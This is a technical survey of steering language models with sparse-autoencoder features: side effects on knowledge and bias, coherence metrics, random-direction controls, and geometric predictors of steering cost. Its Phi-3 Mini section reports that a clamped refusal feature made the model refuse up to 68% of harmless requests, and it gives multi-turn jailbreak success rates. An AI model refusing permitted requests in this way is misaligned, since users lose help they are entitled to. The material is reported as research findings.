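Researchers measure the side effects of amplifying a feature by testing the model on unrelated tasks while the feature stays amplified. Such tests can show whether the model can still solve a maths problem, or whether its answers on unrelated subjects have changed. AxBench scores fluency and relevance, but only in the steered response, so it does not test for either effect.

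### Knowledge and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, using coefficients from −20 to 20. It measured the model's ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. If these coefficients are multiples of a feature's highest observed activation, as in the company's earlier demonstrations, the coefficient of 10 that led Claude to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside the range where accuracy stayed close to normal.

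Even inside the range, steering had unintended effects on the model's answers. As the coefficient went from −5 to 5, a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points. A feature about immigration raised the anti-immigration share by only 4 points.

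Some of this spread may reflect correlations between opinions in text, since people who oppose abortion may also be more likely to oppose immigration. In preliminary tests on the same two topics, Anthropic found that prompting was about as specific as feature steering, so steering may not be the cause of the spread.

Amplifying either a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. At a coefficient of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But the study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question.

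### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a small Microsoft model, Phi-3 Mini, safer. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that were active as it refused, which were fewer than 100 of the 24,576 in an SAE at the sixth layer. They then clamped candidate features to an activation of 12, one at a time, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

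The table compares two settings of this feature against a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
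|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, unsafe requests | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusal rate, safe requests | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success rate of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature made the model refuse more, but it did not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Without steering, the refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones. This gap was 50 points with the feature clamped at 10 and 28 points at 12. With the system prompt, the gap was 51 points. The prompt also stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp did, and it had almost no effect on the ability tests.

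O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers, so refusals do not explain its lower test scores. Accuracy fell in every group of MMLU subjects, including mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than any other. With the feature set to 12, its MMLU score was only 11 points above chance.

They also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, to see whether the damage was specific to refusal. The losses were similar or larger, and the model generated a statement that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature at every token, whatever the feature's subject. A trial with Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. The refusal rate for unsafe WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59% and GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

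Claude could be steered within a certain range without side effects, but Phi-3 Mini had no such range. Its outputs mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, and its MMLU score had already fallen by ten points at a value of 10. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary widths, so comparing them does not show which of these explains the difference.

Later tests on reasoning also found losses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified, one at a time, three features of Gemma 3 12B that had ranked highest in a search for reasoning features. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so with two of the features the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy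 fell from 26.7% to 20% and 10% with two features and did not change with the third. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 problems.

Side effects also depend on which tokens are steered. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared its SAE method with earlier ones on MMLU. When steering was applied to every token, the earlier methods failed at their best settings, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses. The new method's side effects were small. Steering only the last token of the prompt may avoid much of the damage when the steering only needs to influence how an answer begins, but it would not help maintain a style over a long text.

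### Automatic steering compared with prompting

Goodfire's Auto Steer tool selects SAE features automatically. Given a request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the prompt. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

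| Model and measure | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. Prompting did no harm, but on the larger model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, partly because many requests asked for what the model already did. "Professional", for example, scored 4.9 without any request. A fair comparison would measure the loss of coherence at the same change in behaviour. That would require testing several steering strengths, but the study tested only Auto Steer's default.

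Most of the drop in accuracy came from requests that conflict with answering an exam question. A request to be educational lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7%, the level expected from guessing, while a request to be concise left it at 60.8%. An answer also counted as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. The drop therefore partly reflects failures to state an answer, and may overstate how much knowledge the model lost.

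*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an earlier forum post on this project, reported a smaller coherence loss of about 0.6 points in January 2025 experiments with everyday prompts. In one example, a story about a magical forest, steered towards creativity, repeats the word "ideas" every few words. Readers notice this kind of failure immediately, but later work showed that an automatic check can easily miss it.

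### The steering grid

Most feature labels come from the texts that activate a feature most, and researchers usually check them by steering that one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test is too narrow. They arrange experiments in a grid whose columns are negative and positive steering coefficients and whose rows are three conditions: one feature alone, several features together, and a random direction that disturbs the activation by the same amount.

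Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models use a narrow vocabulary when they answer open questions about themselves, such as what fascinates them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the features most closely tied to this vocabulary and steered them on such questions and on unrelated tasks, including a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a flat tyre. They used coefficients of up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, because the typical length of an activation differs greatly between the models (about 1,577, 772 and 35 respectively).

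One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model denied having thoughts or emotions. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Suppressing the feature reduced this to 3.1%, as expected. But amplifying it also reduced the rate, to 34.4% at a coefficient of 500 and 0% at 1,000. The model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher about pondering the nature of thought. Testing only a negative coefficient would have supported the label but missed this change in voice.

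A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result than the one in Qwen, since the text remained as varied as normal at a coefficient of −200. At that setting, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The new voice did not simply replace the disclaimer, since the 61% of answers that still had one also used "we".

### How researchers measure coherence

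There are four common ways to check whether steered text is still coherent. The simplest is a set of rules for detecting obvious breakdown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen flagged a text if it had fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. They describe such detectors as standard in steering research.

A second method computes the steered text's average negative log-probability per token under the unsteered model, or the exponential of that average, called perplexity. A high value should indicate strange text.

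The third is lexical diversity, measured by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. For the Gemma feature, it was about 0.67 in normal text and 0.24 at a coefficient of −400. Because the ratio varies with the kind of text, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide it by its unsteered value on the same prompts, so that 1 means normal diversity. They also call a text intact if it repeats no sequence of five words and has a type-token ratio above 0.60.

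The fourth method is to have a language model judge the text, as AxBench does.

For the Qwen disclaimer feature, the rules and the diversity measures disagreed:

| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged by the rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Diversity relative to normal | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
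| Intact texts | 29% | 90% | 93% | 12.5% | 0% |

The rules check for a word that repeats immediately, so they miss a phrase that returns every ten words. They would also miss the story full of "ideas". For the philosophical voice at 500, the rules flagged none of the 96 answers, but only 12 were intact and most of the others recycled a few phrases. At 1,000, where the disclaimer had disappeared completely, the text was hardly usable, but the rules flagged only 2% of it. Amplifying three Qwen features together on unrelated tasks reduced diversity to 0.35 of normal and left no text intact, but the rules again flagged nothing.

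Perplexity can be lower for nonsense than for coherent text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and a new voice is not. At a steering strength of 500, the disclaimer feature gave the model a philosopher's voice and raised the average negative log-probability to 6.8 times its normal value. Another feature turned answers into single words separated by commas, but raised the value to only 1.3 times normal. A perplexity limit set between these two levels would accept the strings of words and reject the philosopher's voice.

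Diversity can also mislead, because a random jumble of words scores high. Suppressing one group of three unrelated features produced text with a diversity of 1.17, but the rules flagged 54% of it. The two measures therefore work best together. Neither the 0.60 threshold nor the five-word rule has been checked against human ratings.

Language-model judges can notice recycled phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed language models ten pairs of text sets without saying which set came from steering, and in eight pairs the models described the steered set as looping or repetitive. All the steered sets had passed the automatic checks. It is less clear how far to trust a judge's exact score. In a small validation of AxBench's judge, its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about the same as the correlation among the people (0.57), but this agreement is only moderate.

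These results cast doubt on any earlier report of clean steering that measured only repetition and length. They do not affect AxBench, which used a judge. Multiple-choice tests such as those in the Claude study have a related limit, since a model that can still choose the right letter may be unable to write a varied paragraph. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked only their own outputs, so nobody knows how many older results would change.

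Steering can still work with few side effects. In Llama, amplifying the top feature brought its vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers to unrelated tasks, with a diversity of 1.09 and 83% of texts intact. Llama was also the only model whose SAE had been trained on the instruction-following version, but three models are too few to show whether that was the reason.

### Three features that Qwen can lose one at a time

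The joint row of the grid tests whether features can substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. The features' decoder directions are close to perpendicular, with pairwise cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Suppressing any one feature at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at −500 produced texts with the right layout and no meaningful content. The soup recipe had a misspelled title and a difficulty level of "Beginner (Vc. 100+)", the tyre instructions listed invented codes such as "CCL", and the engine explanation repeated the phrase "high-pressure".

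Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each feature is replaceable but that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with content. If so, tests of one feature at a time would underestimate the damage from steering several.

However, steering three features at once also moves the activation farther than steering one at the same strength. The sum of three perpendicular unit vectors has length √3, or about 1.73, and here it is 1.91 because the directions overlap a little. Joint suppression at −500 therefore moves the activation about as far as suppressing one feature at −955. At −1,000, suppressing any one of the three features alone also breaks the engine explanation.

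In a fairer comparison, with pushes of similar size, placeholder text such as invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts with all three features suppressed and in 1 of 90 with only the philosophy feature suppressed at −1,000. This suggests that the combination matters, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama, one feature at matched strength reduced diversity about as much as three did when the coefficient was negative (0.27 and 0.30). When it was positive, three reduced diversity much more than one did (0.42 and 0.79).

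The choice of features had a clearer effect. Five other groups of three features, pushed by the same amount, produced no placeholder text in 360 attempts, but the rules flagged between 8% and 54% of their texts, compared with 4% for the original three.

### Random directions of the same size

A large enough push in any direction might damage a model. To separate the effect of direction from that of size, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen along 50 random directions at a strength of −1,000. This made activations about 1.6 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees, almost the same disturbance as suppressing the three features together. Placeholder text appeared in 6 of 2,400 completions (0.25%), compared with 7 of 72 (9.7%) when the three features were suppressed. In three of the six random cases, the detector had wrongly flagged ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets.

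This comparison covers only one kind of damage. The repetition and length rules flagged 8.5% of the random-direction texts and 4.2% of the texts for the three features, and diversity was 0.65 and 0.56 of normal, respectively. In Qwen, direction therefore determined how the text failed more than whether it failed. The seven placeholder texts came from only three prompts, four of them from the recipe prompt. On that prompt alone, placeholder text was still much more common with the features, appearing in 4 of 12 texts compared with 2 of 400 for random directions.

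There is stronger evidence from the other models that damage depends on direction. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 21 of 36 texts on unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same size broke 2 of 120. In Llama, suppressing three features cut diversity to 30% of normal, while random directions left it at 90%.

Superposition suggests a possible reason, which the study did not test. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a random push of 345, the size used in the Gemma comparison, would shift a typical feature's readout by only about 7. The joint push moves the activation equally far but shifts the readouts of three features by about 200 each, which makes those concepts overwhelmingly strong. If this explanation is right, distance from normal activations is a poor measure of how much harm an intervention will do.

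There are other controls besides matching the size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of steering with the difference between two averages, also computes a vector after shuffling the labels on the contrasting texts. Another control is matched to the real vector by its effect on predictions for unrelated text. If the real vector changes the target behaviour no more than this control does, its effect on that behaviour may be part of a general disturbance.

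### Eleven side effects compared across methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. It measures eleven side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The composite score is the average loss across these measures, with each loss taken as a share of the measure's full range.

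Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. This held under almost any weighting of the eleven measures. The methods that need no training, including SAE features, generally had the worst trade-offs. Averaging hides some differences, since a small loss on every test can give the same score as a large loss on a few.

The table shows results for selected methods on Gemma 2 9B, each at the strength with the best overall score. All three measures use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 and show the change from the unsteered model.

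| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Spherical steering | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

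A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, was the strongest of these methods, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Steering with the SAE features lowered the output's relevance more than it raised its concept score. With the labelled feature, the loss of relevance grew from 0.30 to 0.44 when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The features were taken from AxBench's list without the selection that later studies found very useful, so a well-chosen feature might give better results. The random direction is also not a matched control, because its strength was chosen separately.

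Weak steering with certain methods raised the smaller model's MMLU score as a side effect. Steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or lowered the score below its unsteered level. This suggests that the added concept interacted with the test, since a general disturbance should lower the score in both directions.

Spherical steering rotates an activation towards a target direction without changing its length, so it avoids the unusually long vectors that large coefficients produce. It had almost no effect on the 9B model. On the 2B model it raised the concept score by 0.08 but lowered fluency by 0.23, so keeping an activation at its natural length is evidently not enough to prevent damage. These results do not test manifold steering, because spherical steering does not follow a curve fitted to a concept.

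### What studies measure and what they leave out

Studies now usually measure side effects through fluency, relevance and multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Some also test mathematics, social bias or refusals. Few measure lexical diversity or compare results with random directions of matched size, although both changed the interpretation of results in the grid experiments. Almost none test programming or long conversations, except for conversations that try to get past a model's refusals. Studies mostly report false statements in free text, like the one about Turing, as anecdotes.

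It is difficult to test how steering affects unrelated behaviours because there are so many of them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how 67 behaviours respond as the strength of steering towards one of them increases, and limits that strength so that the text stays coherent. The study uses several kinds of prompt because a side effect can appear only when the prompt allows it. It steers with directions for whole behaviours, and no comparable measurements exist for a large set of SAE features.

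The experiments with curved paths did not include such tests. They measured next-token predictions or the strength of a trait. Yang and colleagues list the curved method of Raval and colleagues in their catalogue, but it is not among the 23 methods they tested. A smoother path from Monday to Thursday may well preserve a model's other abilities better than a straight one, but nobody has measured MMLU accuracy, lexical diversity or refusals along the two paths.

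## Tests of whether geometry predicts how a feature steers

Measuring how well a feature steers requires running the model many times with that feature amplified, but its decoder direction is available as soon as the SAE is trained. If the arrangement of these directions predicted steering, researchers could choose features that steer well without running the model. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does, though only indirectly for manifolds, because none of them began with features known to lie on a curve.

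### Steering cost

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues measured each feature's steering cost, the smallest coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They tested coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. If a model refuses 30 of the prompts without steering, 36 at a coefficient of 2 and 43 at 3, the feature's steering cost is 3.

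They began with the 300 features that stood out most for being active on safety prompts but not on neutral text. They then dropped any that hardly changed the model's output, a check modelled on the output score of Arad and colleagues. This left 75 to 300 features for each model and layer.

The main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. The similarity to the single nearest neighbour was also recorded. The table gives Spearman correlations with the size of the steering coefficient each feature needed. These correlations compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that features with more similar neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients.

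| Model and layer (depth) | Features that reached the threshold | Density, those features | Density, all features | Nearest neighbour, those features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 (77%) | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 | −0.299 |
| Same layer, SAE four times as wide | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 | −0.404 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 (85%) | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 | −0.425 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 (92%) | — | −0.125 | −0.149 | −0.150 |
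| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 (48%) | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 | −0.490 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 (86%) | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 (47%) | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 (72%) | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 (50%) | 98 of 113 | about 0 | 0.275 | about 0 |

The best result is a moderately strong correlation in the 9B Gemma model, where density accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank. In Llama, the strongest correlation is −0.266, for the nearest neighbour at layer 15, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Khan and colleagues note that the correlation at layer 20 is stronger in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one. But layer 20 is halfway through the larger model and three quarters of the way through the smaller one, so relative depth, as well as model size, could explain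 the difference.

Excluding features that never reached the threshold makes the correlation much stronger in one case. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, the correlation is −0.512 without the 27 such features, but −0.222 when they are included and ranked as the hardest to steer. If crowding made features easier to steer, we would expect these 27 to be the most isolated, and evidently they were not.

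The correlation reverses sign in Qwen. The 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, and density was unrelated to cost among the other 98. Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAE type, BatchTopK, but the Llama SAE was also BatchTopK and its correlations had the usual sign. They also mention that the Qwen SAE's training data left out certain unusually long activations, which may be the better explanation.

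### What the cost measurements can support

The correlation vanished at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, where much of the steered text broke down. Activations there are about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, so by the study's account the same coefficient steered 2.5 times as strongly. Layer 36 of the larger model had the opposite problem, with 46 of the 100 features never reaching the threshold. Khan and colleagues conclude that the method stops working near the output, but a grid of coefficients fitted to each layer might change that result. The correlation also did not weaken steadily with depth. In the smaller Gemma model it strengthened from layer 20 to layer 22, and in Llama density was a slightly better predictor at the deeper layer.

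Density can help rank features, but it does not predict which coefficient to use. A regression on density, nearest-neighbour similarity and joint activity predicted the logarithm of the coefficient needed to reach the threshold with a cross-validated R² of 0.025 in the 9B model at layer 20 and 0.068 in the 2B model, where 0 means no better than guessing the average. At layer 36 the R² was −0.698, much worse than guessing the average. The study attributes these results to the coarse grid of coefficients. Of the 88 features that reached the threshold in the 2B model at layer 20, 87 needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. But such ties also weaken a rank correlation, so a nonlinear relationship or too few features for the regression probably contributed as well. Classifying features by whether they needed a coefficient of 3 or less worked better, with an AUC of 0.82 in the 9B model and 0.61 to 0.74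 in the others.

The measurement of refusal was also crude. A program searched each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it missed refusals worded differently. In a check on 160 responses, an independent judge found 80 refusals, and the program caught 46 of them, a recall of 57.5%. Khan and colleagues argue that, because of such errors, the true relationship is probably stronger than the one they report. That would follow if the errors were random, but they depended on the coefficient, with agreement with the judge falling to 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. If crowded features tend to produce the stock phrases while isolated ones produce softer refusals, the program's errors would create part of the correlation.

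The study did not measure side effects. It removed obviously broken responses, about 24% of responses at layer 20, using rules for short outputs, immediate repetition and very improbable text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's grid experiments showed how much damaged text such rules let through. All the prompts concerned safety, so a feature that also made the model refuse harmless requests, as the one in Phi-3 Mini did, would have seemed easy to steer with.

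### Stability and collateral spread

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to directly predict the side effects of steering. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M (a very small research model), Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token of passages from Wikipedia. Some passages strongly activated the feature, some were random, and some activated it weakly or not at all.

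The stability score measures how consistently a feature steers the output across passages. For each passage, the steered logits minus the ordinary logits give a vector with one number per vocabulary token. Stability is the mean cosine similarity between these vectors and their average, so it is 1 if steering always shifts the logits in the same direction. A second version uses the absolute value of each similarity, so a feature that pushes along one line, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, also counts as stable.

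Duan measured the side effects of steering, or collateral spread, by counting the features of another SAE, one to four layers later, whose activation changed by more than 0.05, and averaging this count over the passages. Dividing it by the average length of the logit change gives the collateral per unit of effect. Without this division, a feature could seem precise just because steering with it has little effect.

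The predictors included the length of the decoder and encoder directions, how often features are active together, and crowding, which is defined much like neighbour density but ignores the sign of the cosine similarity. Another was the direct-logit footprint, the size of the logit change that the decoder direction would cause if it skipped all the remaining layers. The best single predictor differed from model to model:

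- In GPT-2, crowded features disturbed more of the later features (ρ = 0.466).
- In Pythia, crowded features were less stable (−0.360), while a larger footprint went with more collateral (0.391).
- In Gemma, features with longer encoder directions were more stable (0.350).
- In Llama, a larger footprint went with more collateral (0.464), and longer decoder directions went with higher stability (0.366).

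Combining the predictors worked better. On held-out features, predictions from a regression that excluded activation strength correlated with stability at 0.40 to 0.59 and with the collateral count at 0.38 to 0.63. The geometric predictors alone predicted the collateral count nearly as well in GPT-2 (0.512) and Llama (0.540), but barely at all in Pythia (0.087).

As a practical test, Duan used the regression to rank held-out features, then steered on new passages with the 25 to 32 features ranked cleanest and the same number ranked messiest. The table shows the main comparison for each model, using the version of stability that ignores sign. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The second column gives the number of layers between the steered activation and the output.

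| Model | Layers left | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 1 | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.174 and 0.214 (n.s.) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.220 and 0.212 (n.s.) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The ranking found features that were better in both respects only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there is not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. In Pythia, the features rated clean also had larger effects overall, so the two groups weren't well matched. The collateral difference in Gemma is under 4%, and roughly 1.5 percentage points of that come from a slightly larger logit change in the clean group, which lowers the ratio. The most useful result is in Llama, where collateral was 26% lower with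 almost identical effect sizes. With an SAE four times as wide, the reduction shrank to about 15% and was no longer significant.

### Why no single predictor carries over

Part of the reason is how the SAEs were built. In the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, every decoder direction has the same length, so length can't predict differences in steering. In the Llama SAE the lengths vary, and a longer direction adds a larger vector at the same coefficient. Average crowding is about twice as high in GPT-2 and Pythia (0.39 and 0.37) as in Gemma (0.18). The GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs use ReLU, Gemma's uses JumpReLU, and Llama's uses TopK. Duan did not test every model with every SAE type, so the study can't show whether a given difference comes from the model or the SAE.

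The number of remaining layers probably matters too, though Duan does not discuss it. In Pythia only one layer follows the steered activation, so little can alter the decoder direction's direct effect on the output. That would explain why the footprint predicts collateral in Pythia and why stability is so high. Stability is lower with four layers left and very low with 13 or 15. With only four models, which also differ in size and training, the evidence for a trend is weak, but such a trend would be expected if each layer's response to steering depends on the text.

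Steering in Gemma may have had hardly any stable effect to predict. In the version of the score that penalizes changes in opposite directions, the two groups scored 0.10 and 0.08. Completely unrelated changes would score about 0.06 if all 256 test passages enter the average, because each change is part of the average it is compared with. The steering was also very weak. Duan used a coefficient of 1, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of up to 400 in the instruction-tuned version of this model. At that size, rounding errors might account for some of the change.

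The strength of steering affects the conclusions in GPT-2 as well. With the coefficient doubled to 2, the difference in stability remained, but the difference in collateral was no longer significant. A ranking that predicts the side effects of weak steering may therefore fail to predict them at the strengths people use to change what a model writes.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem through features' effects on the logits. If a feature works as a steering direction, its effect should point the same way in every context. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, the same model and layer as Duan's Gemma experiments, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each.

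Their intervention removes a feature instead of amplifying it. They run the model once with the SAE's full reconstruction in place of the activation, and once with the same reconstruction minus the feature. They then subtract the first run's logits from the second's to get the effect of the removal, free of the SAE's reconstruction error. They repeat this in up to 64 contexts where the feature is active and classify the shape of the resulting cloud of effects.

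They expected the shape to depend on what a feature is for. A value-like feature represents a fixed piece of information. A feature for Paris may be relevant whether the text asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations, so one might expect it to have a similar effect each time. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. In one of their tasks, the model sees a string of random words, "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and later the same string without its last word, so the right continuation is "enlarged". A feature that helps with copying has to raise the logit for "enlarged" here and for a different word in the next prompt, so its effect on the logits should change with the prompt.

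To find value-like features, they trained a mask on the RAVEL editing test, with a city's country as the fact to change. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks, such as copying and applying made-up rules, and kept the features that were active in at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all the prompt formats. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is unlikely that all of them represent facts about cities.

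The table counts features whose effects shared one direction, meaning effects in two different contexts had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8. "A few dimensions" covers looser patterns, mostly clouds that spread over two to eight dimensions. The value-like totals leave out features with too few measurable effects.

| SAE type | Value-like features | One direction | A few dimensions | Pointer-like features | One direction |
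|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% | 135 | 0 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 50 | 1 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 54 | 2 |

Consistent effects in one direction are very rare in all three SAEs. Of the 239 pointer-like features (some of which appear under more than one task), 159 had effects that fitted none of the categories and 74 had diffuse effects. A feature that is useless as a fixed steering direction can still be important to a computation. Removing nine pointer-like features together from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

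The threshold is strict, however. If every effect has a similarity of s with the average effect and the deviations are unrelated, any two effects have a similarity of about s². The most stable group in Duan's study, the clean features in Pythia, had a stability of 0.879, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.77 between two effects and would narrowly fail. The test also includes all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so a feature that reliably raised the ten tokens someone cared about would fail if the small changes to all the others varied from one context to the next.

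Removing a feature may also produce different results from amplifying it. Removal subtracts the decoder direction only where the feature was active, and only as much of it as was there. If several features carry overlapping information, as under dilution, the others can make up for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, gives this reason for steering in both directions instead of removing features. It reports that in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. Strong amplification avoids this problem, and it might produce more uniform effects because the added vector dominates the activation whatever the text, as in Golden Gate Claude. The results of Hoang and colleagues therefore describe what features contribute at their natural strength, and how far they apply to heavy steering remains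 open. Duan's near-zero stability for Gemma comes from adding a direction, but only a very small amount of it.

### Why a crowded feature can be both cheap and messy

The first two studies seem to give opposite advice, but both can be right. Khan and colleagues recommend trying features in dense neighbourhoods first because they respond to smaller coefficients. Duan found that crowded features disturb more of the model's later features in GPT-2 and are less stable in Pythia. Steering along one feature also shifts the readouts of overlapping directions, in proportion to the overlap, so steering a crowded feature affects many neighbours. These shifts help to reach the target if the neighbours also favour refusal, and are side effects if they concern something else. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) supports the general mechanism. It found that steering features with unrelated meanings changed the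 probability of a target feature's tokens, and did so more when the interference between the two features was greater.

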